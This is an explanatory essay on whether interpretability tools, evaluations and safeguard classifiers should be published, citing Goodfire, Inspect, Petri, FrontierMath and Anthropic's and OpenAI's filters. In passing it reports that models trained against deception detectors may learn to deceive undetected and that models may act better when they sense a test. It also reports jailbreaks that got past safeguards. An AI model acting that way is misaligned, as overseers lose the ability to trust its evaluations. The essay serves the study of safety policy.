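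A more recent example involves optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Clark reports in a newsletter on AI research that Tilde Research examined models trained with an optimizer called Muon and found that many of their neurons stopped learning early and never recovered. The analysis led to a new optimizer, Aurora, which Clark thinks may be the leading one. If so, looking inside models will have directly improved how developers train them.

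### Using the tools to train models

Goodfire, a San Francisco company whose founding team came partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wants to make this kind of improvement routine. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, gives the example of training a model on maths solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to use features to see what each training example would teach, then keep the maths and discard the slang. It compares the change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. It expects models to learn more from each example, which would be a capability gain for anyone who used the method.

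Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes a first demonstration in which a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, flagged claims that the model had probably made up. Goodfire then used the probe's scores as rewards to train the model to correct itself. The resulting version of Gemma 3 12B was 58 per cent less likely to make things up, and Goodfire found no side effects on its other behaviour. Fewer made-up claims make the model's answers safer to rely on and also improve the product for the company that sells them.

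The approach doesn't always work. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports an experiment in which researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder to choose a robot's actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on the feature-based reward, but the robot did not succeed more often.

Critics also worry that this training will ruin the tools. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the common fear that a model penalised for whatever a detector finds may learn to do the same thing in a way the detector misses. In the hallucination experiment, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not change the activations the probe was reading. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing, but acknowledges that the tools may share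 assumptions and therefore fail together.

Hobbhahn and Chan warned that if researchers published good tools for detecting deception, developers might train against them and end up with models that deceive in other ways. Published test questions become less useful in much the same way. The risk that developers will train against detectors is a reason to keep some of them private even if they add no capability. It applies more to particular trained detectors than to the method of making them, since a safety team can use a public method to build a new detector in secret.

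### Selling interpretability

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Its product, Ember, lets customers examine and adjust what happens inside a model. PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* announced another round in February 2026. Goodfire's *Our Series B* names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. The Arc Institute used the company's tools to extract biological concepts from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

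Goodfire can publish its methods and still sell to a hospital or research institute, which probably wants skilled help with its own models. A new training technique would be harder to sell to OpenAI or Google because, as Arrow's argument suggests, they might copy it once they had seen enough to judge it. That gives a company like Goodfire a reason to keep its most valuable training techniques secret, but Goodfire says it expects to release a substantial amount of its work.

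Goodfire has already published one result that could have large consequences. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread much of the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons have a single main meaning that people had failed to spot. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found such a meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. For the much newer Qwen3-32B, the estimate was roughly 90 per cent, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

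Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns that the old and new percentages are not directly comparable. Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since neurons might behave quite differently in combination. But if Cammarata is even mostly right, the low spillover of earlier years becomes less reassuring, since Hobbhahn and Chan had suggested that interpretability added little capability because it didn't yet work very well.

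### Amodei's case for more research and more time

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for wider research, commercial competition and restrictions on China. Amodei wants a reliable "MRI for AI" before models become overwhelmingly powerful. In April 2025, he was willing to bet strongly that one would exist within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

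Amodei argues that interpretability is more likely to succeed in time if the whole scientific community works on it. He also supports a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models, so that they can learn from one another. He doesn't promise in the essay that Anthropic will publish its methods, but Anthropic cited the essay when it released the circuit-tracing code a month later.

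Amodei also writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. This could lead to more research but not necessarily more sharing, because a competitor that invests for commercial reasons has the same incentive to keep its results private.

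He wants to gain time by restricting chip exports to China. He thinks well-enforced controls could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they build the most powerful systems. Publishing interpretability research conflicts with this plan only if the methods also add capability. If published tools saved Chinese developers three months, for example, a one-year lead would shrink to nine months.

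A bigger problem is that Amodei himself doubts, in a footnote, that even companies within democracies could slow down to deal with risks, because AI is worth so much money. If they can't, the lead would do little to give interpretability more time.

### Outside checking against spillover

Some commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post objected that secrecy would stop the tools from getting better, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain and fix small problems. One commenter quoted a writer who would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

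Another commenter argued that publication must help interpretability more in relative terms, because so few people work on it. Suppose 200 people work on interpretability and 20,000 on capability, and a popular paper draws 100 newcomers into each. Interpretability grows by 50 per cent and capability research by 0.5 per cent. But all 20,000 capability researchers can use the paper's ideas at once. If the ideas make each of them 1 per cent more productive, that is like adding another 200 people, twice as many as joined interpretability.

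The main counter-argument is that knowledge that improves safety can't be separated from knowledge that adds capability. One commenter compared this to nuclear physics, where the same theory leads to both reactors and bombs, and thought researchers would often learn only years after publishing an insight whether it had helped safety or capability more. Others added that capability researchers use each new insight to build larger systems that nobody understands, so interpretability never catches up.

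So far, the evidence mostly favours publishing. Outsiders have found serious flaws in the tools, and the documented spillover is small compared with that of RLHF. This evidence is less relevant to methods that use interpretability to train models, because those methods are meant to change what a model can do. Their developers could use the before-and-after test described earlier to measure the spillover before deciding whether to publish. Publishing a trained autoencoder for a model that anyone can already download is much less of a problem.

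## Evaluations: open software and secret test questions

An evaluation has three parts: the software that runs it, the questions or tasks, and the results. The software works however many people use it, and it usually improves as they report faults. The questions can stop being a valid test once developers have trained models on them. Results stay useful after they are shared, but detailed ones can show an attacker how to get past a model's safeguards. An owner therefore has to decide separately whether to share each part.

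### How Inspect works

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released a free framework for writing and running evaluations. The online guide, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, describes three components:

1. A dataset is a table of questions, each with the right answer or instructions for grading.
2. A solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver just sends the question and collects the reply. Others tell the model to reason first, ask it to criticise its own answer, or give it tools and let it work as an agent.
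3. A scorer grades the answer, either by comparing it with the right one or by asking another model to judge.

The guide's example tests whether a model can keep track of what different people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left. The model has to work out where Hannah will look for it. Inspect prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, asks the model to review it, and passes the result to a grading model. It also keeps a log, so researchers can check what went wrong. To run the test on another company's model, they only need to change a setting.

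Because the dataset is separate from the rest, anyone can use the public software with private questions.

Inspect is widely used. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to its code, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests. METR, which evaluates AI agents, built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, abandoned its in-house framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. The playbook makes more of the institute's methods public, such as how to run untrusted code safely.

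Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* argues that the benefits compound as more people use the same framework, because they want similar features and can exchange tests in a common format. Each new user of Inspect therefore not only takes nothing away from other users but may also make it more valuable to them.

Open evaluation software can also help capability work somewhat, since people who build commercial agents need similar software. Bucknall and colleagues accept this risk for shared infrastructure, but think the extra help may be minimal because so much of this software already exists. They also think that sharing general frameworks like Inspect is unlikely to expose sensitive national information. They worry more that a hostile collaborator could hide a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Publishing the code gives other people a chance to find one.

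### Governments testing models together

Singapore has its own framework, Moonshot, and government institutes have used both frameworks in joint tests of models. The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

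The Korea AI Safety Institute lists Moonshot and Inspect as the tools for the early exercises. In the first, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, and found that their methods needed to be more consistent. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in ten languages. Imperfect translations and disagreements over grading complicated the work.

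The third exercise moved on to agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. The UK led the work on cybersecurity, while Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and ran those tests on Moonshot. In one task, the agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not cause real harm. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the judgments.

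Singapore's part of the exercise had 158 tasks. Kenya wrote 10, and the other 148 came from public datasets, often with changes such as turning a question about how to do something harmful into an instruction to do it. Using public tasks saved the institutes a lot of work, but some may have been in the models' training data. That risk mattered less than it would in a safety check before a model's release, because the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods.

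In July 2026, the Network published its first joint guidance for independent evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will next seek agreement on other problems, especially in testing agents. The members still have separate interests. In a statement on the Network's work, the US standards agency NIST (2026) promised that the American testing centre would continue to advocate for US interests.

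### Petri and the value of a neutral owner

Anthropic released Petri, an open tool for testing how models behave, in October 2025. An "auditor" model holds long conversations with the model under test, playing the users and simulating any tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. A researcher can test a new idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work.

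Petri generates new conversations for each test, so it has no fixed answer key for a model to memorise. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that can run the tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use.

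Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also works on Inspect, because it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral and credible.

Anthropic gave Petri away because the test is more valuable to Anthropic if its competitors also trust it, which is not the usual reason for publishing a method. Competitors are more likely to trust a test that Anthropic doesn't control. A company that tests its own models privately gets useful information, but customers and regulators have reason to doubt any good news it reports.

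### How test questions wear out

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can truly solve 40 of them. The model has also memorised the answers to 25 questions from its training data. If these are a representative sample, it could have solved 10 of them anyway, so memorisation adds 15 correct answers and the model scores 55 per cent. In general, if *s* is the share of questions the model can solve and *m* is the share it has memorised,

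score = *s* + *m* × (1 − *s*).

A competing model that honestly solves 50 per cent would appear to be worse.

The consequences depend on the type of test. If a model has memorised answers to a test of dangerous knowledge, it may look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add safeguards it doesn't need. If it has learned to refuse the particular requests in a safety test, it may look safer than it is. The second mistake is probably worse, because the developer may release the model.

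Test owners sometimes put a unique string of characters in published questions so that developers can find them and remove them from training data. This works only if developers look for the string, and copies of the questions may lack it. Most leading companies don't publish their training data, but the research institute Ai2 does for its OLMo models, which makes it easier to check whether those models were trained on test questions. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) argues that safety researchers need this degree of openness to understand what a model has learned.

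Outsiders can instead compare scores on published and secret questions. In the example, the model would score 55 per cent on the published questions but only 40 per cent on equally difficult secret ones. Dividing the 15-point gap by the 60 per cent of questions it can't solve gives the share it has memorised, which is 25 per cent.

### Who owned FrontierMath

Hard test questions are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, approached several funders to pay for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, before reaching an agreement with OpenAI.

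Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 held-out problems, which Epoch keeps to itself. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI therefore has hundreds of difficult problems with solutions that its competitors cannot get from Epoch.

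The public learned about this in stages. Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before announcing the test in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but didn't explain the ownership or access until January 2025, after complaints. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the arrangement. The agreement would have allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with them. In the discussion of the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

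The held-out problems allowed checks for signs of contamination. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report separate scores for two OpenAI models in 2026. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
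| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. If the two sets were equally hard and memorisation explained the whole gap, the model would have memorised about 17 per cent of those solutions. But with only 53 held-out problems in these tiers, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. On Tier 4, both GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the held-out problems. Epoch found no statistically significant difference for GPT-5.4 Pro and no evidence of overfitting for GPT-5.2 Pro. These results are reassuring, though a comparison with so few held-out problems could miss a modest amount of contamination.

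Published work can help solve a test question even if the question itself is secret. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

Evaluators also risk exposing their questions whenever they test a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Epoch had technical trouble with GPT-5.2 Pro and ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's servers received the text of the held-out problems, though not Epoch's solutions.

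Secrecy probably also made mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the models' ranking hardly changed but all their scores rose, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. So for a year and a half, FrontierMath had ranked the models reasonably well but understated how good they all were at mathematics.

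If Epoch had published the problems, more mathematicians could have checked them, and anyone who found an error could have reported it. Publication would not have guaranteed an error-free test, since public tests contain errors too.

### Tests that teach dangerous skills

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain detailed questions and correct answers. Publishing it could help an attacker even if no AI developer trained on it. Tests of hacking ability carry a similar risk.

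*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that hosts the country's AI safety institute, recommends openness by default but makes an exception for such datasets. Under this exception, evaluators should share the datasets only with vetted people who have a legitimate need, and tell everyone else how they created and checked the questions, perhaps with some harmless invented examples.

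The Frontier Model Forum has drawn up more specific rules for biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure:

- Everyone should see the general method, the main findings, the limitations and a sample question, with dangerous details such as the name of a virus removed.
- Trusted experts and government agencies should also see detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might happen.
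- Only those directly responsible for managing the risk should see private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model. Evaluators could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Forum's experts disagreed about techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Many wanted to publish them so that others could reproduce the results, but the Forum put them in the middle level because they could help people misuse models. These techniques can also make a testing kit a source of capability spillover.

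The Forum's members are AI companies, which also have commercial reasons to limit what outsiders can examine. Some experts want companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is sensible because the public depends on that claim being right, and evidence that a model failed at a dangerous task usually helps an attacker less than evidence that it succeeded.

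### When a test becomes training material

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them, and an automated evaluation provides both. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that produces its answer, and software checks the answer. A developer with tasks like these could train a model by rewarding correct answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

A model that practises on hundreds of hard problems, rather than memorising their answers, may get better at mathematics and do well on problems it has never seen. Its score on new questions would then be accurate, but the evaluation would have been used to make the model more capable. If the tasks involved finding software flaws or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, the model could become more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's most restricted category accordingly includes data for training models to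 do better on biology tests.

Developers can also use published questions as templates for new training questions. ISED concludes that withholding a small part of a test gives limited protection, and that evaluators may have to withhold most of it.

Developers can also use safety tests for training, for example by rewarding a model whenever Petri's judge gives it a good score. As with training against interpretability tools, the model might learn only to score well, so the developer would need a different test to check the result.

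Specialist companies now sell developers training tasks with automatic graders. A developer has reason to pay more for exclusive access, because tasks its competitors can also train on won't give it a lead. OpenAI bought FrontierMath for testing, but it was willing to pay for difficult problems on terms that restricted its competitors' access, and it later commissioned even harder ones. People who can write good open tests can therefore earn money by writing private tasks instead. Both markets also need good graders, and this competition makes public-interest testing more expensive.

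### Keeping questions secret while allowing scrutiny

Outsiders can check an open test for wrong answers, repeat the experiment, and judge whether the questions measure what the evaluator says they measure. If everything is secret, they have to trust the evaluator, who may depend on an AI company for money or access. But a fully open test may soon stop working, and some tests are too dangerous to publish at all.

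The simplest compromise is to publish the software and keep most of the questions private. Epoch does roughly this with FrontierMath, where 12 of the 338 problems are public. Anyone can read the instructions that models receive and examine complete attempts at the public problems. This works well for finding faults in the testing procedure but poorly for finding errors in the private questions, as the 2026 corrections showed. Independent experts could review the private questions under a confidentiality agreement.

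Evaluators can usually publish scores safely, but full transcripts would reveal the test questions. They should also publish the margin of error. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. Another model that scores 87 may therefore be no better.

Another option is to keep replacing the questions. Problems from a new mathematics competition, for example, are a fair test for any model that finished training before the competition. But somebody has to keep finding or writing new problems, and if their difficulty changes, it is hard to tell whether models have improved.

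Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test without a secret answer key, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. The problems are public, and a model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the problems now have solutions. Future models could see those solutions in training, but every model Epoch had evaluated by late October had a knowledge cutoff before the first solution.

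This works well for mathematics because a computer can check a proof that nobody has seen before. It would also work for some programming tasks. No comparable checker exists for honesty or for most other kinds of safe behaviour.

ISED suggests that impartial bodies such as the Network's members hold the questions and run the evaluations when tests have to stay secret. A government institute has no AI product to sell, so it has less reason than a company to train on the questions or hide a bad result. It may still favour its own country's companies, and foreign developers may not trust it with their models.

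The developer also has secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides, and considers cryptographic and hardware-based ways to do so. In principle, a secure computer could run the private questions on the private model and release only the score. That would solve the problem Epoch had when it typed its questions into ChatGPT. It would also let a developer submit a model to a custodian it didn't entirely trust.

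For most capability tests, the best arrangement looks like open software with a large set of private questions held by an independent custodian, as long as outside experts can check the questions. For tests of dangerous biology, this may be the only acceptable arrangement. Tools like Petri are better candidates for full publication because they can generate new conversations, but evaluators should still keep some scenarios private in case developers train on the public ones.

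### Who pays for open evaluation tools

Governments fund much of this work, but the sums for maintaining tools can be small. Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that then managed Inspect Evals, expected £53,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for September to November 2025. It had asked for enough to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers to 3, but because of budget limits and a new tax requirement, it could afford only 1.2.

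Arcadia Impact warned that it would be slow to fix faults and review new code, and asked private donors for $50,000 to cover the gap. This is a small example of the free-rider problem, because the contract came from Britain but the US government's testing centre and METR also used the collection.

Users also lost time to the lack of maintenance. Some didn't trust the tests in the collection and ran their own checks, so several organisations were repeating the same work. Two AI safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, contributed money from funds they were responsible for distributing. Hobbhahn thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

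Another nonprofit, Generality Labs, now maintains the collection. According to its *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the nonprofit accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, though anyone can still report a fault. Someone has to spend time checking contributions, even when they are free.

Public funders have offered more for new research. In July 2025 the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, with about £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, to fund research on making AI systems act as intended. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* reports a $1 million partnership with the UK institute in the same month to fund alignment research. At the rate of its autumn contract, Inspect Evals would have cost the UK institute about £212,000 a year, roughly 1.4 per cent of the Alignment Project's initial fund.

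## Safeguard classifiers: filters that add little capability

A safeguard classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads what people ask a larger model and how it responds. If an exchange looks too dangerous, the system refuses or passes the request to a weaker model. The filter does not change the larger model's weights, so a competitor who obtained the filter would not get a model better at coding or mathematics.

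If anything, filters reduce what customers can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent because its safeguards interfered. Capability spillover should therefore not stop developers from sharing filters. Some developers give them away, but Anthropic keeps its most important ones private.

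### Missed harms and wrongful refusals

A classifier typically scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones.

Suppose that 100 of every million conversations are dangerous.

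| Share of dangerous conversations blocked | Share of harmless conversations blocked | Dangerous conversations missed | Harmless conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.38% | 5 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 500 | 16% |
| 99% | 2% | 1 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The first two rows use refusal rates that Anthropic has reported for its 2025 and 2026 filters, and the other figures are invented. The lower threshold in the last row catches four more dangerous conversations than the threshold in the first row, but it also blocks about 16,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile for biological weapons but not for rude language.

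### Filters that anyone can download

Meta's Llama Guard is one of the best-known open filters. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image filters, compared Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, with other tools. The study tested whether filters can change their decision about the same picture when the rules change, which is hard for a filter that learned one set of rules. It also measured speed, since users often have to wait for the filter.

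OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains why changing a classifier's rules is difficult. Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier isn't given the written policy and has to infer it from the labels, so a new policy requires new labels and more training. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the written policy as input along with the content and reasons about whether the content breaks it. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and start using it the same day.

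OpenAI released two sizes of the filter in October 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It kept a stronger tool that works the same way, Safety Reasoner, for internal use. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them on a test that applies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 per cent, the larger open filter 46.3 per cent and GPT-5, then a leading general model, 43.2 per cent. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores suggest. A filter that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time if its mistakes were independent.

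OpenAI made the filters by further training its existing gpt-oss models, so the report also gives some evidence on whether safety training adds capability. On a multilingual knowledge test at the highest reasoning setting, the larger filter scored 80.9 per cent and the original model scored 81.3. At the lowest setting the filter was 4 points ahead, so the extra training may have improved capability slightly. Since the original models were already public, the release gave competitors little new capability.

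The open filters are slow, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner should examine. Even so, safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of total computing power in some of its launches.

A free filter still needs supporting software and people to maintain it. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord set up, provides some of this. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* page records $28 million in initial funding and a growing collection of open filters from companies such as Mistral and Roblox. Osprey, its tool for investigating abuse, processes more than 50 million events a day at Bluesky and other organisations.

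ROOST bought the private technology of a company called Cove and published it, and it helped Discord open its own tools, according to Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Buying a tool to publish it is a practical way to pay the owner for giving up exclusivity. A release is also hard to reverse. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a resource that nobody can withdraw.

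### What Anthropic publishes about its private filters

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules let Claude help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured that rise on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

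The first version checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was obvious only from the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement that reads the whole exchange. On its own, this change made the filter use about 50 per cent more compute, so they split the work into two stages.

In an intermediate design, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about a tenth of conversations. The average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the second filter on everything. In the final design, the first stage is a probe that adds almost no compute because it uses activations Claude has already calculated. The probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and for those conversations the system combines the probe's score with the second filter's.

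| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Weights and a short report | Method and test results | Method and test results |
| Withheld | The stronger Safety Reasoner | Trained filters | Trained filters |
| Reported protection | 46.3% on several policies at once | 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded | 1 serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
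| Refusals | Depend on the user's policy | 0.38 points more | 0.05% of traffic |
| Computing cost | Up to 16% of the total for OpenAI's internal version | 23.7% extra | About 1% extra |

The rows are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's filter covers any policy a customer writes, while Anthropic's papers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The improvement between Anthropic's two versions is also smaller than it looks. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, so most of the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent had causes other than the new design. The rebuilt design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found three or four in the 198,000 attempts on the newer version, so finding only one could partly be luck. The reduction in computation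 is much clearer.

Another developer could follow the published method but couldn't use Anthropic's probe directly, because the probe depends on the activations of one particular Claude model. A different model would need its own probe. For this part of the system, publishing the method therefore gives other developers most of what they could use.

### A filter for conversations about nuclear weapons

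A private company can't easily judge which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that classification rules allowed them to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the results.

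Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. For those figures to be consistent, roughly 73 per cent of the test prompts must have been harmful, while in real use hardly any are. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of those 80, yet in real use it would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

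When Anthropic tried the filter on part of Claude's traffic, the filter raised false alarms on some conversations that only discussed news from the Middle East. A second system that summarised groups of flagged conversations classified these as harmless. The filter also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also described this as a plan. There is little public evidence that any other developer has followed Anthropic's approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published five months later, deals mainly with the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials, a related problem.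 It mentions that nuclear information is sensitive and that it is still unclear which safeguards developers should build.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the list of warning signs than for the classifier's design, because the list could show a weapons programme what the US government watches for. A published classifier trained on the list might reveal some of the same information. A developer that wants a similar filter can get the method from Anthropic but probably needs the agency's help with the warning signs.

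### Whether openness helps attackers more than defenders

Companies that rent a closed model usually get some filtering with it, but those that run an open-weight model often have to add their own. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners who favoured open safety tools. It argues that open tools let outsiders check for mistakes and let communities adapt filters to their own languages and cultures. Some standard accuracy measures also need a filter's probability scores, which closed services may not provide.

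Safety filters need local adaptation. In ordinary chat, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85.3 per cent on the knowledge test in Spanish and 60.2 per cent in Yoruba. OpenAI did not report how well it filters content in either language. A Nigerian company could test the open version in Yoruba and train it further, without waiting for OpenAI to decide that the market is worth serving.

The case against releasing a filter is that attackers can then study it in private and try as many attacks as they like. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) quotes David Krueger, an AI safety professor, who expects the release to make such filters easier to bypass. Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, so the release could also harm companies that don't use the open filter.

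Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepts some short-term harm but expects public scrutiny to produce stronger defences eventually. Robert Trager, a co-author of several of the race models discussed earlier, thinks determined attackers will succeed anyway. He says his group accidentally found a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95 per cent of the time. He still thinks open filters are useful against less determined attackers.

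Trager's argument is convincing for harassment, spam and most other everyday abuse. It is weaker for biological and nuclear weapons, where determined attackers are the main worry and making an attack slower or less reliable is valuable. François and colleagues cite the US cybersecurity agency's view that open security tools generally help defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway. But attackers can't get Anthropic's trained filters unless Anthropic releases them or fails to protect them.

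Independent testers can examine a private filter without everyone else getting a copy. British and American government institutes have tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Such testing is a limited substitute for openness because Anthropic chooses who gets close access. Even so, expert testers outside the paid programme found ways to defeat the intermediate two-stage design across a wide range of questions.

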